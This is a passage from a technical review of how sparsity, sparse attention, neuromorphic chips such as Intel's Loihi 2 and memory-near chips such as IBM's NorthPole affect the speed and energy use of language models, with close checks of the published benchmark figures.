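A developer who isn't tied to the 2:4 pattern can remove whichever weights matter least. But Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that developers can usually remove only about 50% of the weights this way before quality falls too far, and at that level none of the existing GPU programs they considered beat dense multiplication. If half the weights are zero in random places, 31% of the groups of four contain too many nonzero values for the 2:4 units. Lu and colleagues therefore run most of the work on those units and handle the rest separately. Their method runs whole models up to 1.41 times as fast as Flash-LLM, which is another sparse program, so this figure doesn't measure the gain over a dense model.

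*Celty* (2026), which describes a GPU program that skips zeros in both weights and activations, does give a dense baseline. With 50% sparsity in both, LLaMA-2-13B generated text 2.28 times as fast as with Nvidia's dense library, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose sharply from 4.9 to 7.2. The dense LLaMA-2-7B usually scores about 5.5 on the same text and has about half as many weights to fetch, so a user wanting speed would do better to run the smaller model.

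A network trained with zeros from the start can adapt to them. The best-known tests used machines from Cerebras, whose chips are event-driven and keep their memory on the same silicon as the processor. *SPDF* (2023) pretrained a GPT model of 1.3 billion parameters with up to 75% of its weights held at zero, then trained all the weights while fine-tuning the model for particular tasks. Pretraining took 2.5 times fewer operations, and accuracy on those tasks hardly fell. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) extended the approach to Llama-2 7B, which recovered its accuracy on fine-tuned tasks with up to 70% zeros.

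The 2.5 figure is based on a count of operations. For training speed, both works compare the speedup on a single 12,000 by 12,000 matrix multiplication with the theoretical gain, and *SPDF* takes its plot from a 2021 talk by Sean Lie of Cerebras. One multiplication on Cerebras's own machine is weak evidence of how long a whole training run would take.

### Activations that are already zero

Activations are a more promising target because many of them become zero without any pruning. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Developers later replaced it with smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) argues for returning to ReLU on the grounds that the choice of function barely affects quality.

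In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025) used squared ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones. About half the activations were zero at the start of training, and in a model with 7 billion parameters the share rose to between 84% and 98%, depending on the layer. They hadn't explicitly trained the network to produce more zeros, and they don't explain the increase.

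With that many zeros, nearly every group of four values fits the 2:4 pattern. Haziza and colleagues kept the two largest values in each group and lost only about 1% of the nonzero values, the same share they would lose if 90% of the values were zero at random. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 63 billion tokens, and its final error was 2.652, compared with 2.651 for the dense version.

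The backward pass was harder because the hardware requires the sparsity pattern to hold across tokens, and a neuron that is silent for 99% of tokens may break the pattern by firing for ten in a row. Haziza and colleagues shuffled the tokens to spread out these bursts and left 5% of the neurons dense. Without the shuffling, the error stopped falling at 2.919.

This experiment tested only model quality, because the software simulated the sparsity on dense hardware. In separate tests, the feed-forward layers ran up to 1.3 times as fast. If those layers take half the training time, the whole run would go up to about 1.13 times as fast.

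The 2:4 pattern also skips only half the work, although the zeros would allow skipping 90%. Madhyastha and colleagues therefore combined 2:4 weights with Venom, an activation pattern that can skip more than 90% of the values, and made single multiplications 6 to 7 times as fast. They created the activation pattern with what is in effect expert routing inside an ordinary layer. They sorted each layer's neurons into groups, used a small router to choose groups for each token, and placed tokens with the same groups next to each other.

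Training with sparse steps alone damaged the model, so the researchers finished each run with dense steps. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 30,000 of each to match the loss from training with dense steps alone. They estimate that a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, which would make the whole run 1.37 times as fast as an all-dense run.

Madhyastha and colleagues list a speed-up of 1.387 for a model with 7 billion parameters, but this doesn't fit their recipe of 10,000 sparse and 38,000 dense steps. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the run would be only 1.26 times as fast as one with 48,000 dense steps. If each sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, the whole run is 1.13 times as fast. All these numbers are estimates from single multiplications, as they did not time a complete run.

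Cetin and colleagues, at the Japanese company Sakana AI and Nvidia, measured whole models and allowed zeros in any position. They trained with ReLU and a small penalty on activations, which left fewer than 1% of the neurons in a feed-forward layer active for an average token. Their software packs the nonzero values tile by tile while the GPU is still writing out the results of the previous multiplication, so it needs no separate pass over the data.

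The table shows results for models of four sizes, each trained with and without the penalty and the new software. The changes are relative to the dense model.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse | Speed of running | Speed of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
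| 2 | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

The largest model also used 17% less energy per token. Part of its increase in training speed came from a larger batch, which fit in memory because the model was sparse. This is the strongest evidence that skipping scattered zeros helps on a GPU, and skipping more than 99% of the activations yielded a gain of about a fifth.

### Sparse attention

The benefits of sparse attention are much clearer, at least for long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and two later reports from the Chinese developer DeepSeek describe how its models avoid most of this work.

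DeepSeek-V3.2 has a small extra component, the indexer, which gives every earlier token s a rough score for its relevance to the current token t:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\; q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The model computes the short vectors q and the weights w from the current token, and the vector k from the earlier one. The full attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the last token in a text of 131,072 tokens, it uses one in 64 of the earlier tokens.

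A GPU can skip these gaps efficiently, unlike scattered zeros, because the model keeps or drops each token's whole entry, which is a long run of numbers in memory. All the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) also use the same selected tokens, so the GPU can reuse each entry it fetches.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the full attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The indexer was the only change to the architecture, so comparing the two models isolates its effect quite well. They did about equally well on DeepSeek's benchmarks, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test with long texts.

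The indexer still scores every earlier token in every layer. Each score takes little compute, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the total grows with the square of the context length and becomes a significant part of the compute used for attention.

DeepSeek's next models merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one before choosing among them. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its key-value cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), some layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises that model's computation per generated token by only a quarter.

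Part of the saving in computation comes from lower-precision numbers rather than sparsity. The cache is smaller because the model merges entries, shares them between layers and stores them in fewer bits. Skipping tokens doesn't shrink the cache, since a token that one query ignores must stay in memory in case a later query needs it. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens.

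DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, on texts of 64,000 tokens, so the technique works in training too. It probably matters most for reinforcement learning, where models write long chains of reasoning, and for agents doing long tasks. It saves little on short texts, because attention is a small part of the computation there.

### Missing hardware or lost quality?

Researchers disagree about whether hardware or model quality holds fine-grained sparsity back. Cetin and colleagues blame a mismatch between scattered zeros and GPUs built for dense matrices. The Cerebras work on Llama makes a similar argument and adds that the memory wall slows GPUs down. *Towards Structured Dynamic Sparse Pre-Training of BERT* (2021) instead attributes the slow adoption of one kind of sparse training to its weak results on language, and Lu and colleagues think quality is why pruning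 stops at about half the weights.

Madhyastha and colleagues tested zeros in the weights and in the activations of the same 1-billion-parameter model, using only sparse steps. With 2:4 sparsity in both weight matrices of the feed-forward layers, the loss rose from 2.758 to 2.844. With 2:4 sparsity in the activations, it was 2.755, no worse than the dense model. Each side therefore seems to be right about one kind of zero. Sparse weights lower the model's quality, which a better chip would not change. Activations can be sparse with almost no drop in quality, so the main obstacle to using them is hardware and software.

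The result for activations may not hold for every kind of network. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that squared activation functions lowered an image model's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, though capping large values recovered most of the loss.

Even perfect hardware would gain less than the share of zeros suggests. In Cetin and colleagues' design, a feed-forward layer has three matrices, and the chip must multiply by the whole first matrix to determine which neurons are active. The inputs to that multiplication are mostly nonzero, so an event-driven chip would have to do it too. If feed-forward layers take 80% of the arithmetic and skipping zeros in the other two matrices adds no overhead, the model's total work falls by a factor of about 2.1.

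Low-precision number formats also compete with sparsity. Nvidia says its 4-bit format needs up to 3.5 times less memory than 16-bit numbers, often with less than a 1% difference in accuracy from 8-bit numbers. A developer who can tolerate a small error gains more from the 4-bit format than from 2:4 weights. Haziza and colleagues argue that developers are running out of bits to remove, which would make sparsity more attractive.

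### What the gains amount to at the frontier

Only sparse attention has worked on very large models. V4-Pro, which uses it, has 1.6 trillion parameters, while the training experiments with scattered or 2:4 zeros used models of at most 7 billion. It is also unclear how the gains change with model size. Cetin and colleagues measured larger gains as their models grew from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, but Madhyastha and colleagues' larger model needed a higher share of dense steps.

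All these methods can help with training. The best measured gain from activation sparsity over a whole model is 1.2 times, compared with an estimated four to five times for mixture-of-experts models. The two approaches might work together. Madhyastha and colleagues say their method also suits mixture-of-experts models, but both models they trained were dense.

Cetin and colleagues compared dense and sparse models fairly, by running both on the same GPUs, but these were H100s, which are no longer current. The evidence from Cerebras lacks a comparison with a current GPU over a whole training run.

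DeepSeek uses sparse attention in its main models. In its summaries of V4 and V4.1-Flash, it attributes their efficiency to mixture-of-experts, attention, compression and low precision, and doesn't mention skipping individual zeros in the feed-forward layers. Nvidia has sold hardware for 2:4 sparsity since 2020, so developers have had years to adopt that pattern, but they have had good software for activations with scattered zeros only since 2026.

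## Intel's Loihi 2: a language model and learning on the chip

An event-driven chip can skip zeros wherever they fall and change its connections without moving data to a distant memory, and Intel designed Loihi 2 to do both. Researchers have used it to run a language model and to learn new objects on the chip, and in both cases they compared it with Nvidia hardware.

### Cores that hold their own memory

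Intel introduced Loihi 2, a 31-square-millimetre chip with up to 128 neuron cores, in 2021. Each core holds up to 8,192 neurons and stores all the synapses leading into them in up to 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory. The chip has no external DRAM, so a model that doesn't fit on one chip has to be spread over more. The cores share no clock. Each one processes its messages and then waits for the others to finish the same time step. A time step can take less than 200 nanoseconds.

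Neurons on the first Loihi all followed versions of the leaky integrate-and-fire model. On Loihi 2, each neuron runs a short program that can add, multiply, compare and branch, so developers can build units that behave quite unlike biological neurons. A spike on the first chip carried only its timing and source, while a spike on Loihi 2, which Intel calls a graded spike, can also carry an integer of up to 32 bits, though usually 8. The receiving core multiplies its weights by this integer. Plain spikes avoid that multiplication, but Intel describes the extra energy as negligible. One graded spike can carry a value that might otherwise take dozens of plain spikes.

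Graded spikes let the chip run fairly ordinary networks in an event-driven way. In a sigma-delta network, a neuron sends only significant changes in its value. If its values over four steps are 5, 5, 5 and 7, it sends 5, then nothing for two steps, then 2. This suits video, where most of the picture stays the same between frames. It probably helps less with text, because each token usually differs from the one before.

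### Hala Point

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, its largest Loihi 2 system, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It has 1,152 chips in a chassis the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as an owl's brain, and 128 billion synapses. It draws at most 2,600 watts, less than four H100s.

Intel says Hala Point reaches 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, the same number that Katti and colleagues list for Loihi 2. According to the small print, this was measured on a test network that received random noise as input, with only 10% of its possible connections present and 10% of its neurons active. Intel also claims up to 20 quadrillion operations per second for the whole system, but lists only 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. Even if each synaptic operation counts as two operations, a multiplication and an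 addition, the total is less than a twentieth of 20 quadrillion. The larger number probably includes operations that the chip skipped. If so, Loihi 2's rating already includes much of what it saves through sparsity. The H100's rating of 5.65 trillion also assumes sparsity, but only the 2:4 pattern, which skips half the work. Loihi 2's lead is therefore weak evidence that it would be more efficient on an ordinary network.

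Storing a trillion weights at one per synapse would take about eight Hala Points (1,000 billion ÷ 128 billion synapses). This estimate is a minimum because, at Intel's limit of 120 million synapses per chip, each synapse has only about one bit of memory, and most models need more than one bit per weight.

### A language model without matrix multiplication

The language model that researchers ran on Loihi 2 uses very simple weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, restricted every weight in the model's large matrices to −1, 0 or 1, times a scale shared by the whole matrix. Such weights are called ternary. Multiplying an input by 1 leaves it unchanged, and multiplying by −1 flips its sign, so the weighted sum becomes

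$$y_i = \sum_{j:\,W_{ij}=1} x_j \;-\; \sum_{j:\,W_{ij}=-1} x_j$$

To get ternary weights, the software divides each weight by the average magnitude in the matrix, rounds to the nearest whole number and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the weights are 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.6, the average magnitude is 0.45 and the weights become 1, 0, 1 and −1. With inputs 1, 2, 1 and 1, the chip computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and scales the result to 0.45. The original weights give 0.3. Because the error is large, the network has to learn with the rounding in place. About 35% of the weights in the finished model are zero, and an event-driven chip can skip them.

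Attention was harder to replace. It multiplies matrices that the model computes afresh for each text, so ternary weights alone don't remove the multiplication. Zhu and colleagues tried making two of those matrices ternary as well, but training failed to converge. They switched to a recurrent unit, which keeps a running summary h of the text and updates it at every token t:

$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot c_t$$

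The vector c holds new information from the current token, and f, with values between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to keep. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors number by number. If, at some position, f is 0.75, the old value is 2, and the new information is 6, then the updated value is 3. The unit resembles a leaky neuron whose leak depends on the current token.

The model therefore still multiplies, but far less. In a layer 1,024 units wide, a number-by-number product takes 1,024 multiplications, while multiplying by a full matrix would take about a million. The summary also stays the same size however long the text gets, which suits a chip with no external memory for a growing key-value cache. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent language models have known weaknesses in handling long texts and retrieving details from them.

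They compared their model with a standard transformer on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33% on average.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Transformer | Without matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 15 billion | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 100 billion | 50.7% | 49.9% |

The gap goes from 0.8 points to 1.8 and back to 0.8 as the models grow, although Zhu and colleagues say it narrows. They project that their design will overtake the transformer at around 10<sup>23</sup> training operations. Their largest run used about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, by the six-operations rule, so the projected crossover is at about 60 times the computation of that run.

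The design doesn't remove matrix multiplication from training either. The backward pass multiplies the errors by the layer's inputs to get the change for each weight, and neither the errors nor the inputs are ternary. Zhu and colleagues report a 25.6% faster training step, but their baseline was a slower implementation of the same ternary model, so the figure doesn't measure a gain over a transformer.

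### One block per chip

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2025) describes how the researchers put the 370-million-parameter version on Loihi 2. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Intel Labs, called the paper work in progress.

The model has 24 blocks, each with one recurrent unit and one feed-forward layer. Abreu and colleagues gave each block its own chip and divided the block's work among 120 cores. The chips pass along one vector of 1,024 numbers as graded spikes. Each graded spike carries a 16-bit value, unlike the all-or-nothing pulses of spiking language models such as SpikingBrain.

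Some of the model's steps fit the chip badly. Normalisation, which keeps the values in a layer at a stable size, needs the sum of the squares of all the values, but each neuron can access only its own state. Abreu and colleagues therefore added neurons solely to collect this sum. Loihi 2 also works with integers, so they estimated square roots from a small lookup table and refined the estimate in five rounds.

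The researchers checked accuracy by imitating the chip's number formats on a GPU. The model did as well as the original with 16-bit activations, but its average score fell by 11% in relative terms with 8-bit activations. They also ran a block on the chip and checked that its outputs closely matched the simulation. The first and last layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, weren't on the chip. The last layer would need seven more chips.

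When Loihi 2 processes a prompt, a new token enters the model at every time step and all 24 chips work at once, each on a different token. When it generates an answer, each token has to pass through all the blocks before the next can start, so only one chip is busy at a time while the other 23 use power just to stay on.

### Twice or ten times less energy

Abreu and colleagues compared Loihi 2 with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU module for robots and cameras. They reported that Loihi 2 had up to three times the throughput and used half the energy. Later papers often cite four times the throughput and a tenth of the energy. For example, *Spike-driven Large Language Model* attributes these figures to deploying the model on multi-chip Loihi 2 systems, and cites Zhu and colleagues.

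The larger numbers come from a later version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, which added the Loihi 2 work. The results in both papers are dated January 2025 and come from the same generation of chips and the same software versions, but the energy calculations differ. The table compares the two papers' numbers for writing text at a length of 1,000 tokens. The power column is the product of the other two.

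| System | Tokens per second | Energy per token (millijoules) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, measured on 24 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 16.8 |
| Loihi 2, projected from one chip | 71.3 | 59 | 4.2 |
| Same projection, with a 20% slowdown | 59.4 | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| Jetson, Llama-style transformer (400 million parameters) | 14.9 | 719 | 10.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen transformer (500 million) | 14.0 | 785 | 11.0 |
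| H100, transformer (370 million) | 22.9 | 5,600 | 128 |

For the projection, the researchers measured one block on a single chip. They multiplied the block's time by 24 and assumed that one chip would work at a time while all 24 drew idle power. Because this ignores communication between chips, Zhu and colleagues allowed for a slowdown of about 20%, which gives 59.4 tokens per second at 70.8 millijoules per token. Comparing these figures with the Jetson's gives the fourfold and tenfold gains.

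Abreu and colleagues had also run all 24 blocks together and measured the energy directly. The full system used 405 millijoules per token, nearly six times as much as the adjusted projection. The 20% adjustment adds time but no power, so it implies a system drawing 4.2 watts, but the real system drew four times as much. That was more power than the Jetson drew, so the full system used less energy per token than the Jetson only because it finished each token sooner.

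The measured saving is therefore a factor of about 1.8, and the tenfold saving is a projection. Abreu and colleagues expect further optimisation to bring the 24-chip system close to the single-chip estimate, and they may be right, because the software was at an early stage.

Even the smaller gain combines the effects of the chip and the model. The Jetson couldn't run the software for the ternary model, so it ran transformers with 16-bit weights. These transformers were also 8% to 35% larger. A transformer compressed to 4 bits would have been a stronger baseline, because the Jetson would have had a quarter as much data to fetch.

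### The comparison with a data-centre GPU

The Jetson draws at most 15 watts and normally serves one user, while data-centre accelerators are designed to process many tokens at once. A chip that outperforms the Jetson at generating a single answer could still perform much worse than those accelerators in a data centre.

Abreu and colleagues also compared Loihi 2 with an H100 running the transformer. For a single user, Loihi 2 was nearly twice as fast and used about a fourteenth of the energy. But a single small model uses little of an H100's capacity. The H100's memory can deliver this model's 0.74 gigabytes of weights more than 2,000 times a second, yet the GPU generated only 23 tokens per second, so it probably spent most of its time launching small operations.

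The H100 did much better at reading long prompts, where it can process many tokens together. With the same ternary model and a 16,000-token prompt, it read 84,600 tokens per second at 0.9 millijoules per token, while Loihi 2 read 6,632 per second at 3.7 millijoules per token. The H100 was about 13 times as fast and used about a quarter of the energy. Training is more like reading a long prompt than writing one answer, so this result is more relevant to the growth of AI capability.

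The experiment also allows a more realistic estimate of how many chips a large model would need. Each chip held one block of about 12.6 million weights (12 × 1,024²). That is about a tenth of the chip's maximum number of synapses, and roughly what fits if each weight takes up a byte. At this density, a trillion weights would fill about 70 Hala Points and draw up to 180 kilowatts. By contrast, Mistral Large 4, which has slightly more weights, fits on four of Nvidia's B200s when compressed to 4 bits. Fewer Hala Points would be needed if Intel packed ternary weights more tightly.

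Larger models would also strain the links between chips. Abreu and colleagues found that the slowdown levelled off beyond five chips, and they expect the design to scale well as they add layers. But in their test each block fit on one chip. If a trillion-weight model had 100 blocks, each block would spread over about 800 chips, and the chips would have to exchange data within blocks as well as between them. Hala Point can read 16 petabytes per second from the memory inside its cores but move only 5 terabytes per second between chips, about 3,000 times less.

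### Learning 40 objects on the chip

Learning on the chip might give a model new abilities, which running it more efficiently does not. Intel hopes that neuromorphic language models will one day learn continuously, and says this could save gigawatt-hours by making periodic retraining unnecessary. The best evidence so far that Loihi 2 can learn comes from a much smaller task.

Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, trained the chip to recognise 40 classes of object in videos from OpenLORIS, a robot-vision dataset. They showed it the objects one after another, in a single pass. Ordinary networks do poorly under these conditions because learning each new object overwrites what they learned about earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

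A network trained in advance turns each video frame into a vector x of 1,280 numbers. Loihi 2 compares x with stored vectors called prototypes. Each prototype is the set of input weights w of one neuron. The neuron multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w and adds the products to get the similarity y. The more similar a prototype is to x, the sooner its neuron spikes. The first spike silences the other neurons and determines the answer. If no neuron spikes, the chip treats the object as new, and an unused neuron stores x as its prototype.

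After an answer, the winning neuron changes its weights by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r\,x - y\,w)$$

where α is the learning rate and r is 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The first part is Hebb's rule with a reward signal. The second keeps the weights from growing without limit.

For example, suppose a prototype has two weights, 1 and 0, the input is 0.6 and 0.8, and α is 0.1. The similarity is then 0.6. After a right answer, the first weight stays the same and the second rises by 0.08, which turns the prototype towards the input and barely changes its length. After a wrong answer, the weights fall by 0.12 and 0.08, which turns the prototype away from the input and shortens it. Each prototype's learning rate falls as it accumulates correct answers, which protects what it has already learned.

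Hajizada and colleagues acknowledge that their Loihi 2 version sets each prototype when it first assigns the neuron and never adapts it afterwards. The fully adaptive version runs only in simulation. The hardware test was therefore closer to storing well-chosen examples than to gradual learning, though a later update would use as much energy as the first.

The table compares Loihi 2 with the Jetson on one step, which means recognising one sample and learning from it. The Jetson ran the same method as Loihi 2 and two alternatives: replay, which stores old examples and trains on them again, and SLDA, a statistical classifier.

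| Method | Hardware | Accuracy, 1 shot | Accuracy, 25 shots | Time (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking prototypes | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Prototypes | Jetson CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| Prototypes | Jetson GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 | 9.15 |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 | 17.04 |
| SLDA | Jetson GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 | 20.17 |

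Loihi 2 ran the method 1.6 times as fast as the Jetson's CPU and used 1/70 of the energy, with slightly lower accuracy. This is a large and credible saving for a battery-powered robot. An earlier version of the paper reported that Loihi 2 was 70 times as fast as the best alternative on an edge GPU and used 1/5,600 of the energy. In the revised version, which uses efficient programs for the rival methods, Loihi 2 was 6.5 times as fast as the most accurate of them and used 1/403 of the energy.

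Most of the saving came from keeping memory close to the processor and power low. Loihi 2 did about six times as much arithmetic as the Jetson for the same method. The rival methods differed about a hundredfold in arithmetic but less than twofold in GPU time, because the GPU spent most of each step launching operations. Updating only the winning neuron saved no time either, because the learning circuit still reads every synapse that could change. Running the circuit once per sample, instead of at each of the 20 time steps, made the whole process 5.6 times as fast.

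The comparison also leaves out the network that turns frames into vectors. Even when compressed, this network uses 6.7 millijoules per frame on the Jetson, not counting idle power. Learning with prototypes adds 1.15 millijoules on the GPU and about 0.01 millijoules on Loihi 2. If the Jetson still produced the vectors, moving the learning to Loihi 2 would reduce the whole system's energy use by only about 15%.

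### The credit-assignment problem

The 40-object task needs only one layer of learning. The winning neuron gives the answer, so it is obvious which weights to change when the answer is wrong. In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the answer through thousands of later neurons. Working out how much each weight contributed to an error is called the credit-assignment problem.

Backpropagation solves it exactly. For a neuron j inside the network, it computes

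$$\delta_j = f'(a_j) \sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

Here δ<sub>k</sub> is the error at each neuron k that receives j's output, w<sub>kj</sub> is the weight of that connection, and f′(a<sub>j</sub>) is how strongly j's output responds to its input. Suppose j feeds two outputs through weights of 0.5 and −2, and both outputs are 1 too low, so each has an error of −1. If f′ is 1, δ<sub>j</sub> is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. This is positive, so j should become less active. Both outputs need to rise, but j lowers the second more than it raises the first.

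Hebb's rule uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection, which isn't enough to work this out. A reward signal sent to the whole network doesn't help much, since "too low" would wrongly suggest that j should be more active. The network could try small random changes and keep those that raise the reward, but with millions of weights changing together, the effect of any single change is too small to separate from the rest. Calculating the right change for j requires the weights and errors of later neurons, which on Loihi 2 are often in other cores or on other chips.

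Three-factor rules partly solve this problem. They combine the activity at both ends of a connection with a third signal, such as r in the 40-object task. On the first Loihi, this signal was mainly a broadcast reward. Intel redesigned the learning circuits on Loihi 2 so that each neuron can receive its own third signal, such as its own error, which makes approximations of backpropagation possible. But something still has to compute those errors and deliver them. Hajizada and colleagues avoided this by training one layer on top of a fixed network, so their 40-object experiment doesn't test whether a three-factor rule can train a deep network.

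E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues introduced in 2020, goes further. It works on recurrent spiking networks, where the usual method stores the network's whole history and sends errors backwards through time. In e-prop, each connection instead keeps an eligibility trace e, a running record of how its recent activity affected the receiving neuron. A learning signal L brings that neuron its share of the current error, and the weight changes by

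$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\eta \sum_t L_j[t]\, e_{ji}[t]$$

Each trace needs only local information and is computed forwards in time, so the network can learn while it runs. But e-prop ignores the part of the error that neuron j causes later through other neurons. Bellec and colleagues used e-prop in simulation to recognise speech sounds and play simple Atari games such as Pong. These tasks are harder than sorting ready-made vectors into 40 classes, but much smaller than training a language model.

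A chip could also keep learning in a limited way. Backpropagation would train the main network on GPUs, and a local rule would then store new facts as they arrive. The 40-object system works roughly like this, and so does Dragon Hatchling, a language model whose Hebbian memory runs on GPUs. This kind of learning would make a finished model more adaptable, but developers would still need GPUs to train the next one.

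### Where the programme stands

Loihi 2 remains a research chip. In July 2026, Intel's page on its neuromorphic programme, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, still described Loihi 2 as the second-generation processor and Hala Point as the largest system, and mentioned no successor. Nvidia has released three new generations of data-centre chips since 2021.

Intel offers the hardware to its research community, which had more than 200 members in 2024, including companies, universities and government laboratories. Ericsson, for example, is using the hardware to develop telecommunications models. Intel says it wants to turn the technology into commercial products and calls Hala Point a prototype for that purpose.

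According to the same page, Kapoho Point, a board with eight Loihi 2 chips, can run models with up to a billion parameters. That figure matches the chips' maximum number of synapses, but at the density of the language-model experiment, the board would hold about 100 million parameters. Intel warned in its 2021 description of the chip that the technology would be economically viable only if each chip could hold much more, because larger models would otherwise need too many chips.

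## Chips that compute beside or inside memory

Chip designers can keep memory close to the processors, as in Loihi 2, without using spikes, and the resulting chips run ordinary language models. IBM's research chip NorthPole and commercial chips from Cerebras and Groq use this design. Other designers go further and perform the multiplication inside the memory cells.

### NorthPole, TrueNorth's successor

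The IBM team that built TrueNorth, led by Dharmendra Modha, also built NorthPole. In *False Positives and False Negatives*, Modha (2026) lists both among three chips that his team got right on the first attempt. He says American defence agencies have given the programme more than $225 million since 2008. NorthPole's 256 cores multiply ordinary matrices of 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit integers, instead of sending spikes between neurons as TrueNorth did. Modha has described the team as "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture. NorthPole's main remaining brain-like feature is that each core has its own 0.75 megabytes of memory.

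This memory is SRAM, which sits on the same silicon as the processor. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching data from external DRAM takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading SRAM. SRAM is also faster. NorthPole's cores read their SRAM at a combined 13 terabytes per second, about four times the rate at which an H100 reads its external memory. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. NorthPole's cores hold only 192 megabytes in total, about 1/400 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, so even a small language model needs many chips.

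*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 cards, each with one NorthPole chip. Each of the model's 14 layers had its own card, and the output layer used the other two. The system served 28 users in 14 pairs, with different cards working on different pairs' tokens at the same time. This kept nearly all the cards busy, unlike the Loihi 2 chips when generating a single answer.

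The researchers ran the same model on four types of Nvidia GPU. The table shows some of their results, with the energy per token worked out from each card's power and throughput.

| Chip | Users at once | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second per card | Energy per token (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 0.99 | 1,772 | 24 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 406 | 1,724 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 3,347 | 209 |
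| A100 | 64 | 20.06 | 3,190 | 125 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.34 | 1,381 | 52 |

IBM's headline claim is that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. That compares it with an H100 serving one user, which is a very wasteful way to run an H100. The advantage falls to 8.8 times when the H100 serves 16 users, and to 2.2 times against the L4, a small GPU for running finished models. GPU operators have to choose between low energy use and quick answers, but NorthPole offered both. Each user got tokens about 5 times as fast as from the H100 with 16 users and 47 times as fast as from the L4.

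Even these smaller ratios are uncertain. Appuswamy and colleagues measured NorthPole's power but assumed that each GPU drew a fixed amount, 700 watts for the H100, however many users it served. They concede that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. In the Loihi 2 comparison, an H100 serving one user drew only 128 watts, though with a much smaller model. The figures also leave out the power used by the server that holds the cards. A similar IBM server draws 615 watts when idle, almost as much as the 672 watts of all 16 cards. But IBM made NorthPole with a 12-nanometre process, several generations behind the H100's, so a modern version should do better.

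### From one server to a rack

In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025), DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues expanded the design to a rack of 288 cards. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 84 cards, so the rack holds three copies. Each copy serves 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token, or about 360 tokens per second for each user. One copy drew 10 kilowatts, including its servers, and produced 10,341 tokens per second, so each token used about 1 joule.

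That is about 40 times as much as the cards used per token in the smaller test, for a model less than three times as large. Part of the difference is due to the servers, and part is due to most of the cards being idle at any moment. The 84 cards form a pipeline of more than 80 stages, and each user's current token can be in only one stage at a time, so 28 users keep about a third of the cards busy. More users would fill the pipeline, but their key-value caches wouldn't fit in the chips' memory. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length of each conversation to 4,096 tokens, they had to halve the number of users to 14.

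They didn't test a GPU for comparison. If the H100's energy use grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would rise from 209 millijoules for the smaller model to about 560 for the larger one, not counting its server. NorthPole's energy advantage may therefore disappear at this size, although its answers would still arrive several times faster.

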